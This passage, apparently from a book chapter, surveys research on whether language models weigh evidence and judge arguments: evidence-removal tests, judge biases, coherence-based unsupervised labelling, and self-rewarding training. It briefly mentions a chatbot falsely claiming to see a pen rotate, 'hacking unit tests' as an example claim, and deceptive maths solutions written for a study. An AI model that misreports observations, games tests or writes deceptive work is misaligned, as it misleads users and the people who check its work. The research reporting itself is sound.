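Deletion can't show whether a model's verdict would follow evidence that contradicts its prior beliefs. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this on current models by giving AI agents 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets that record which genes are active in individual cells. They also made edited versions of each dataset. In one, they shuffled the cells and renamed identifiers, which should not affect the answer. In another, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in a third, they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

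The main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
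| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The agents handled surface changes well. For the Claude models, shuffling and renaming changed answers no more often than running the same agent twice. The agents did much worse when the evidence was removed. In one run, after the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, the agent noticed that it was missing but chose it anyway, calling it "the only option left". Across runs with the evidence removed, the Claude agents reported 35 per cent of the time that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84 per cent of those cases. This was partly due to the multiple-choice format, as adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit they received for the original answer.

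It can be rational to keep an answer when reversed data contradict it. If an agent's knowledge favours PECAM1 by 99 to 1 and the data favour another gene by 20 to 1, the odds are still about 5 to 1 for PECAM1. There is some sign that agents weighed the evidence this way. When they kept the old answer, they claimed full support from the data in only 13 per cent of runs, compared with 84 per cent when they followed the reversal. But in most runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed biologically ordinary reversals in only 67 per cent of runs, barely more than the 61 per cent for all reversals. If they had weighed the data against what they knew, ordinary reversals should have persuaded them much more often.

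The researchers then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. When the data were reversed, the agents followed them in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent with the real names. So the agents could analyse the data, but they often answered from what they already knew instead. This counts against the claim that models lack sensitivity to evidence altogether, but it also shows that a correct answer on a familiar topic is poor evidence of that sensitivity.

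### Trials of bowling balls

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found nearly the opposite tendency. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about whether a treatment raises or lowers a medical outcome, with reports of the trials that answer them. The researchers replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

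Replacing the real treatments made the models answer "uncertain" more often when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had about the real treatments. Even a prompt that encouraged scepticism raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. One model's answer included a plan to subtract the standard group's result from the "ladder" group's. Another model's answer suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. An answer about cocaine in an HIV treatment expressed doubt about the report's reliability, but such explicit doubts were rare.

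Whether this is evaluation depends on what the model is supposed to judge. If the task is to judge what the trials would show assuming the reports were accurate, the models were right to ignore the absurd names. A logician can likewise say that the sodium argument's premises would establish its conclusion if they were true. The made-up words are also evidence against retrieval, because there are no published opinions about blirbex for the models to repeat.

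If the question is whether a bowling ball treats the illness, believing the report is a serious mistake. Suppose the odds against the treatment working are a million to one, and a favourable report would appear with probability 0.8 if it worked and 0.001 if it didn't, through fraud or a corrupted file. The report multiplies the odds in favour by 800, but they are still 1,250 to 1 against, so a sensible reader should conclude that something is wrong with the report.

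A careful doctor would say both that the trials report a benefit and that nobody should believe them. The multiple-choice format leaves little room for such an answer, but the researchers found the same pattern when models could answer freely. The models mostly judged what follows from the premises without judging whether to accept them. They may not have done even that much, since trial reports often state their result in words, and a model can repeat "significantly lower" without weighing anything. This may also be why the models followed the text over their knowledge here but not in the gene experiment, where agents had to calculate the result themselves.

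### When the studies disagree

A model can't simply repeat a report's conclusion when several reports conflict. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early test of how models handle such conflicts. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that answer yes or no. By editing the pages, Wan and colleagues found that models of the time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people find important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. This counts against the idea that the models judged pages by how rigorous they looked, but it doesn't show that they followed the evidence, since a page can be entirely about aspartame and cancer and still offer no good evidence.

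Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, set models a harder task in weighing evidence. Mo and colleagues took their questions from this paper's benchmark, MedEvidence, which has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Models read the same studies as the reviewers and chose among five answers, two of which express different kinds of uncertainty. The best of 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 per cent of the questions. The best clinical expert scored higher, though still below 75 per cent, but had too little time to do the reviewers' full analysis.

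One question compares two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, with and without pauses for rescue breaths. None of three trials found a significant difference in survival, so the model answered "no difference". The reviewers pooled the trials and found better survival without the pauses. Pooling can do this because it reduces chance error. If n equally large studies each find an effect of z standard errors, the pooled effect is

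z√n

standard errors. With three studies that each find 1.3, which isn't significant, the pooled figure is about 2.25, which is. A model that counts the studies on each side will miss such effects.

In another case, the model accepted a significant result that the reviewers distrusted because few patients had the outcome and the people assessing it knew which treatment each patient had received. Prompting models to grade the quality of each study didn't fix this kind of error. Changing the order of the studies had no significant effect.

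Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92 per cent of questions where every study agreed with the reviewers and on 41 per cent where none did. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because DeepSeek V3 itself decided whether each study agreed, by answering the question from that study alone. The questions with full agreement are therefore ones it could already answer from any one of their studies. The models tested are now old, and the newest may pool results better.

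### Ignoring results one has just obtained

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* opens with a video in which a man asks chatbots what will happen if he lets go of one end of a pen. They predict the loose end will drop. He then holds the pen level with one hand, and ChatGPT replies that it saw the pen rotate as expected.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. A model labelled each step of a sample of runs, 619 according to Science News, as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on. In 68 per cent of these runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 per cent it stated a hypothesis that it never tested,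 and in just 26 per cent it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it.

These figures count runs, and one lapse is enough. If an agent obtains 20 results and overlooks each with a probability of 5.5 per cent, it will overlook at least one in

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68 per cent

of runs. Similarly, an agent that never meets contrary evidence has nothing to revise. The rate of ignored evidence was also lower in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent) than in routine procedures (82 per cent), where a result often matters less. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. Still, Ríos-García and colleagues found that supplying the early steps of a successful run didn't help in the harder domains, which suggests that the agents' difficulty wasn't just a poor start.

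An agent can use evidence and neglect it in the same run. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an agent was given a false statement about electrons and correctly rejected it on the evidence. It then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables refuted.

### Rebuilding moral arguments

Of these experiments, the closest to Alice and Bob's debate is about moral philosophy. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A model saw an argument's premises and had to supply the conclusion, or saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. It usually also saw the passage the argument came from. One argument imagines a machine that guarantees a life of pleasure cut off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational.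 Refusing isn't irrational, so pleasure isn't the only thing of value in itself.

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. When Kierans and colleagues removed the passage from the questions that ask for a conclusion, scores barely fell and often rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27, and GPT-5.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68 in one version of the task. The researchers infer that the models already knew these famous arguments.

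The models may well have recited the famous conclusion about pleasure, but the result doesn't establish that. The premises were still in the prompt, and a careful reader can work out the conclusion from them without the passage. Changing a premise would be a better test than removing the passage. If the second premise said that refusing the machine *is* irrational, the conclusion would no longer follow, and a model that still gave it would be reciting.

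The test's format also lowers the scores considerably. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. The LLM judge that marked the answers agreed only moderately with a human marker, and no people have taken the test for comparison.

### Order, length, authority and familiar prose

LLM judges also respond to things that aren't evidence, such as the order and length of answers. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65 per cent of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46 per cent and an early version of Claude for 24 per cent. The researchers also padded answers with reworded copies of points already made. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9 per cent of the time.

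Order matters most when the answers are close. Suppose a judge perceives qualities q₁ and q₂ and adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. Its verdict then depends on the order only if

|q₁ − q₂| < b.

Zheng and colleagues chose similar answers to compare, so their figures show that the bonus exists but exaggerate how often it would change a verdict between a good argument and a bad one. Users can largely cancel it by presenting the answers in both orders and averaging the results.

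A fake reference can make an answer look authoritative. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues edited answers by adding things such as fake references, richer formatting and factual errors. Both human and LLM judges were vulnerable to these edits to some degree, so these weaknesses aren't unique to models. Judges can also miss a real loss of quality. *Can We Trust the Judges?* introduced factual errors into answers in measured steps, and an existing metric of factual correctness tracked the damage better than LLM judges did.

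A model's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because that text may really be better. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. But other developers' models also favoured GPT-4.1's debate speeches, so a general preference for model-written prose may matter more than self-recognition. The trained conceptual judge's steady ratings of reworded critiques don't rule out such a preference, because critiques reworded by a model may be just as recognisably model-written.

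### Believable conclusions

People tend to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" sounds fine because roses are flowers, but it is invalid, since the same form would prove that dogs are flowers. In experiments from 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises.

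| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

On average, these people accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, but they accepted arguments with believable conclusions 47 points more often than arguments with unbelievable ones. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models showed a similar bias.

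The gene experiment suggests that something like belief bias persists in current models. With coded names, the evidence was the same but the agents had no reason to find one answer more believable than another, and they followed the evidence far more often. Belief bias therefore doesn't show that a judge can't evaluate arguments. Most of us wouldn't say that the people in Evans's experiments had no grasp of validity, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not they believed the conclusion. But because of this bias, a fair test of a model should include valid arguments for conclusions that its training text mostly contradicts.

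### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Another test compares a model's verdicts with one another. ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, does this for probabilities and preferences. For example, Cooper and colleagues ask one instance of a model for the probability of A and another instance for the probability of A and B together. Since A is true whenever both are, the answers should satisfy

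P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Let A be "most philosophers will reject utilitarianism in 2100", and let B be "the infinity objection will be widely regarded as decisive". Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30 and, in a separate conversation, gives a probability of 0.35 to A and B both being true. Then the probability that A is true without B would have to be 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, which is impossible. The model may have rated the second statement as more probable because it includes a reason. Neither instance can see the other's answer, so a model can't pass by adjusting one answer to fit the other.

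People often fail this kind of test. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a woman with a history of political activism, to participants. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types for ACCoRD, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. In August 2026 even the best models were well below full consistency. This is a weakness that can be established without human ratings, because inconsistent answers can't all be right. But consistency alone doesn't show that answers are right, since an astrologer could assign perfectly consistent probabilities from the positions of the planets. Preferences can be tested for consistency too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) has models compare every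 pair of items in both orders, then checks whether a single ranking from best to worst could produce all the answers. No ranking could if a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula used earlier for the car that won't start, also fixes how far a probability should move when evidence arrives. People usually move too little. In Ward Edwards's experiments in the 1960s, one bag held 70 per cent red chips and another 30 per cent, and someone drew 12 chips from one of them, 8 red and 4 blue. The odds for the mostly red bag are

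(0.7/0.3)⁸⁻⁴ ≈ 30 to 1,

or about 97 per cent. Most people said between 70 and 80 per cent.

Sohaib Imran and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow Bayes' rule by comparing the probabilities the models assign to competing hypotheses before and after a piece of evidence. The models had only been pretrained, and the larger and more capable ones followed the rule more closely. No human labels had taught them to weigh evidence, so pretraining alone seems to produce some of the ability. But the test uses the model's own estimate of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, so a model could follow the rule closely and still be wrong because those estimates are bad.

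Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models update on new evidence over several rounds. A simulated traveller repeatedly chose among three flights, and the model had to learn the traveller's preferences and predict the next choice. Models without special training improved little after the first round, while a program that applied Bayes' rule kept improving. The researchers then trained models to imitate the program's predictions, including those that were wrong because the program had seen too few choices. These models did better than models trained on the traveller's actual choices, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

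## Can a model learn to judge without human labels?

A pretrained model can be capable of better answers than it gives when asked a question directly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked pretrained Llama 3 models whether claims were true, whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The models often did no better than guessing. Developers usually fix this with human labels, much as a few hundred expert ratings improved Qwen's verdicts on philosophical critiques. Wen and colleagues instead had the models label the items and trained them on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the pretrained model.

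### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

The method starts with unlabelled items x₁, …, xₙ, such as claims that could be true or false. A candidate labelling D gives each item a label yᵢ. To score it, the model reads all the other items with their labels and gives a probability to the label on the remaining one. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the labelling's mutual predictability:

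M(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items).

This is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. A second quantity, I(D), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled "true". The full score is

U(D) = α·M(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

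1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check other code, and hacking them means passing them without solving the task. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the same goes for claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate how confidently a model might predict each label after seeing the other three.

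| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 2 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 |

Labelling every claim "true" gives the best mutual predictability, because anyone who sees three "true" labels will expect a fourth. Such labels carry no information about the claims, so the method excludes them by banning contradictions. The ban can't be used to choose among the other three labellings, none of which contains a contradiction. "False, true, false, true" beats its exact opposite only because the model learned from its training text that people call honesty harmless more readily than lying.

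The penalty for contradictions may not be enough by itself. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so labelling everything "true" loses 4 points. If α is 1, that labelling scores −4.42, which is worse than the sensible one's −0.89. But Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the useless labelling would then score higher, at about −25 against about −45. They also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. ICM therefore repairs contradictory pairs as well, by trying the consistent ways to label each pair and keeping the one with the highest score.

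Nobody can check every labelling of 2,560 items, since there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ of them. ICM searches as follows:

1. Label a few items, typically eight, at random.
2. Pick an item and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
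5. Return to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10, when a change that lowers the score by 5 is accepted about 61 per cent of the time. By the thousandth step, T is about 1.3 and the same change is accepted about 2 per cent of the time. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the labels.

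### How the labels compare with human ones

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on ICM's labels and on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Outside labels | Trained on outside labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question true? | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
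| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One person's choice per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The researchers thought these results looked too good to be true, so they reran the method on a file with the correct labels removed. One researcher also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

The second task bears most on the sceptical claim, because its questions are about common misconceptions. A model that only predicted the popular answer should do badly on them, yet a model trained on ICM's labels reached 91 per cent accuracy. This may be because the training text contains many articles debunking these misconceptions. The questions have also been public since 2021, so the training text may also include them and their answers. Wen and colleagues reply that the untrained model scored only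 about 60 per cent and that they had changed the format of the questions. That makes simple recall less likely, but a model can fail to use memorised answers until it is trained on the task.

On helpfulness, the model's own labels from ICM were better than a single person's for predicting what most people prefer. The correct answers in the test were majority votes among four people, while each human training label came from one person. Averaging many opinions would also produce this result, so it doesn't show that the model judged helpfulness better than people do.

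Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used those labels to train a reward model, which scores replies. They then trained the assistant to write replies that scored well. On average it did as well as an assistant trained the same way on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But the final scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which had probably learned from human preferences.

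### When the model picks up the wrong concept

ICM can only bring out a concept that is already salient in the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems that person would prefer. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

Unsupervised methods do worse when another concept is more salient than the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task in question. They didn't test ICM, but they included a related method that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels items using its previous labels as examples. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly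 chosen one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points.

In another test, the models had to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all the methods, including the one related to ICM, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These tests used a small model, and truth may be more salient to larger ones. But an argument about ethics has many salient features besides its strength, including its conclusion, its tone and the school of thought it comes from. A coherent set of labels could be based on any of these.

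Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method should have been confident about the maths and given the political claims middling scores, but the methods were about equally confident about both. They point out that nobody would notice such a mistake in real use, because people most want these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

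### Why labels that fit together might be right

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this kind of method works. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log₂ P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

χ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set of labels. Its negative is roughly the number of bits that someone with access to the model would need to write the labels down. Labels take fewer bits when they follow a rule the model knows than when they are arbitrary. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

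Coherence can favour answers that are less popular individually. In one example, 30 per cent of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one. Of the other 70 per cent, half use mustard on burgers and, independently, half use ketchup on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are then each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35 per cent. But only 17.5 per cent of people use both mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. A model that maximises coherence therefore doesn't simply repeat the most common verdict on each argument.

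Qiu and colleagues then prove a limit on how far a coherent labelling can mislead. Suppose someone knows the correct labels of N randomly chosen items. With probability 1 − δ, a labelling's accuracy on all the items differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 23 percentage points for a labelling that takes 50 bits to write down, and about 71 for one that takes 500 bits, which is almost no guarantee. There are few short descriptions, so one that fits the known labels is unlikely to fit them by luck. They also prove that, in a worst-case sense, the best source of coherence is the distribution closest to the one that produced the correct labels. They argue that in practice this means a pretrained model.

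The proof requires some known labels, so it doesn't cover ICM, where N is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, based on a heuristic argument, that the pretraining text serves as the known labels in this case, which is why they call the overall process semi-supervised. Coherence acts as a constraint that comes from what the model learned from its training text.

ICM teaches a model to judge without human labels, at least in the narrow sense that nobody rates the items. People still choose the task, write its description and decide what counts as a contradiction. The training text is also full of people calling claims true, proofs wrong and objections weak, so ICM is far from meeting the stricter requirement that the model never see human evaluations.

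The theory also assumes that the pretraining text resembles the source of the correct labels, which is doubtful where most writers share an error. For a model trained only on text from before 1930, for example, the most coherent labels would probably deny continental drift. Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method would find any coherent system of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that the pretrained model makes most such systems improbable, and that people have usually exposed wrong ideologies by noticing conflicts with new observations or ideas. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right system.

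Philosophers have long made a similar complaint about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) explains that one can assess the coherence of a chain of reasoning without looking at the world.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), a follow-up to ICM, used the method to infer how people from particular countries or political parties would answer survey questions. Given the inferred answers as examples in a prompt, the model then predicted answers to new questions. On questions about American politics, it was right 81.9 per cent of the time with ICM's examples and 81.0 per cent with the real survey answers. When the researchers altered ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, the model's accuracy was about eight points lower.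 Coherence therefore helps a model to extend a pattern. But the same method recovered the opinions of both Democrats and Republicans, who disagree, so it can't be detecting which opinions are right. Some countries gained nothing, perhaps because pretraining text contains little about what their people think.

There is some evidence that coherence tracks truth in subjects with a strict structure. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and deceptive ones that were wrong but convincing. A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one alone, but the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another. They conclude that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. This goes too far, because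 nobody had trained GPT-5 to write deceptive solutions that pass the test. A false step in mathematics does tend to conflict with something else, but it is less clear that a bad argument in ethics must do so.

### Rewards from a program

Developers can also avoid human labels by having a program check the model's answers. The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it mathematics and coding problems, without showing it worked solutions first. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded attempts with the right final answer and the required format. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

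Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. When all eight fail, the model learns nothing.

The model's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps, although nobody had rated its reasoning. People had written the problems, but whether an answer was correct did not depend on anyone's opinion.

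Later researchers used even less human material. In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 36 to about 74 per cent by training it on a single problem, though most of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected format. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles, which a computer checked by running the code. The model also got better at mathematics. Bo Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model trained to play simple games against itself also reasoned better outside the games.

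These results are easy to overrate. Wen and colleagues note that even random rewards raised the scores of some Qwen models, which they attribute to leaked test data. Many of these experiments used Qwen. They also cite a finding that a pretrained model, given enough attempts, can solve as many problems as it can after further training. Training may therefore mostly make the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. That would still improve its judgement, since much of a judge's task is to choose good reasoning on the first attempt.

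For Alice and Bob, it matters whether the improvement carries over to arguments that no program can check. In the 2025 comparisons on philosophical critiques, models with extended reasoning agreed with experts little better than models without it, suggesting that the improvement mostly didn't carry over. Canavan and colleagues tested a related kind of transfer. They fitted a simple formula to a model's internal activity to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. The formula ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67 per cent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. On the political statements, the formula followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did.

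So some of what a model learns from checkable questions transfers, more so in larger models, but the model can rely on a more salient feature instead. These experiments are indirect, and models have improved considerably since 2025. A better experiment would start from one pretrained model, train a copy only on checked answers, and compare how well the two judge conceptual arguments whose flaws are subtle but clear once pointed out.

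### A model that rewards its own arguments

When no program can check a model's answers, developers can have the model judge them itself. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this with moral arguments, using a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also learn to judge well. A larger model extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. In each dilemma, a person has two duties. A logic program checked the larger model's formal version of each dilemma and confirmed that the person could meet either duty but not both. Gemma then wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.

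The same model then compared the answers in pairs on logic, rhetoric, contribution to the discussion and overall quality. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders, so every prompt produced 56 verdicts. If it changed its mind when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers turned the overall verdicts into a strength sᵢ for each answer by assuming that answer i beats answer j with probability

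e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν·e^(sⱼ)),

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. With ν = 2, for example, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. Training made answers more probable if their strength, after a penalty for length, was above the average of the other seven.

The model was a reasonable judge by ordinary standards before this training. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it preferred the same argument in both orders about two thirds of the time. In those cases it agreed with the human raters 78.5 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from 55 per cent where the raters barely preferred one argument to 93 per cent where their preference was strongest. If the remaining, unresolved pairs are counted as coin tosses, its overall accuracy was about 69 per cent. The larger, 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma was only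 slightly more accurate on the pairs it resolved but left far fewer unresolved. It also agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

After training, the smaller model's writing read more like a ruling, with more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer of "because" and "though." De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then gave the model tests that were not part of its training.

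| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As a judge of arguments, changes its preference when they swap places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

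The model had become more decisive, and the order of the options affected its verdicts less. It also recognised slightly more often that a dilemma was ambiguous, so its decisiveness didn't come from overlooking moral conflict. But its judgement hadn't improved. It still often sided with whichever person in a quarrel was telling the story. It accepted questionable premises from users somewhat more often, and it did slightly worse on fables. The larger Gemma also flagged more replies for accepting the user's framing after training, although it had flagged over half even before.

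The oddest result is in the last row, where training halved the effect of order on the model's own verdicts about dilemmas, but the trained model was more easily swayed by order when it judged other people's arguments. Where the original and trained models both settled on a preference, they agreed with people equally often. So greater consistency at one task didn't carry over to another that seems closely related.

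De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the easiest premise available, which is usually the user's. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, had a similar effect, cutting changes of verdict to 2.1 per cent but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29 per cent. Two variations of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the chain of thought, likewise improved consistency without improving judgement.

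The declines are small, and the experiment covers one small model, with a single run of each kind of training. No people rated the trained model's arguments. The researchers also never trained the model against a separate judge, so it is unclear whether the declines came from having the model judge its own work or from rewarding argument quality at all. A larger judge might reward better arguments. Still, the study shows that a model can become more consistent in one respect without judging any better, so that kind of consistency is poor evidence of good judgement.

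### Catching a coherent judge that is wrong

As an extreme example, a judge that rated arguments by how often they contain "must" and "should" would never change its verdict when two arguments swapped places, and its rankings would never be circular. A model that detected the pattern could predict each of the judge's labels from the others, so ICM might score the labels highly. But the judge would give the sound migraine trial and the flawed one the same mark, because neither text contains either word.

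Other consistency tests would catch particular faults without human labels. Giving a judge each side's account of the same quarrel shows whether it always believes the narrator, and ACCoRD's questions can show that a judge's probabilities can't all be right. But a judge that always sided with the older person in a quarrel would pass the first test, and one that gave every objection to utilitarianism too much weight could pass both. Comparing a judge's verdicts only with one another can't reveal an error that affects them all consistently.

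An outside check needs answers that don't depend on the judge. Researchers could mix arguments with known flaws into the ones they want judged, such as Bob's objection about infinity, made after Alice has limited her theory to finite cases. Other items could contain a false premise in the user's message, or a calculation whose result contradicts the conclusion. The flawed arguments should be worded decisively and the sound ones hesitantly, so that a judge that followed tone would misjudge both. If the judge fails on 10 per cent of such items, 44 of them give a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure.

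The planted items would have to look like the rest. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political claims, some methods only learned to tell the two sources apart. Planted flaws also work only where logic, arithmetic or an agreed fact settles the answer. No one can plant a correct answer about how much the trolley problem should count against utilitarianism, so a judge that was coherent but wrong about that could pass all of these checks.

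## What happens inside a model when it reaches a verdict?

Suppose two LLM judges both lower their scores for Bob's infinity objection once Alice limits her theory to finite cases. One follows the argument, and the other has learned that objections about infinity tend to fail when the word "finite" appears nearby. If Alice wrote that her theory covers both finite and infinite cases, the second judge would probably go wrong, so that test could tell them apart. But researchers can run only a limited number of tests, and several mechanisms will usually fit all the results. Examining a model's internal calculations can rule out some of those mechanisms.

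### Probes and interventions

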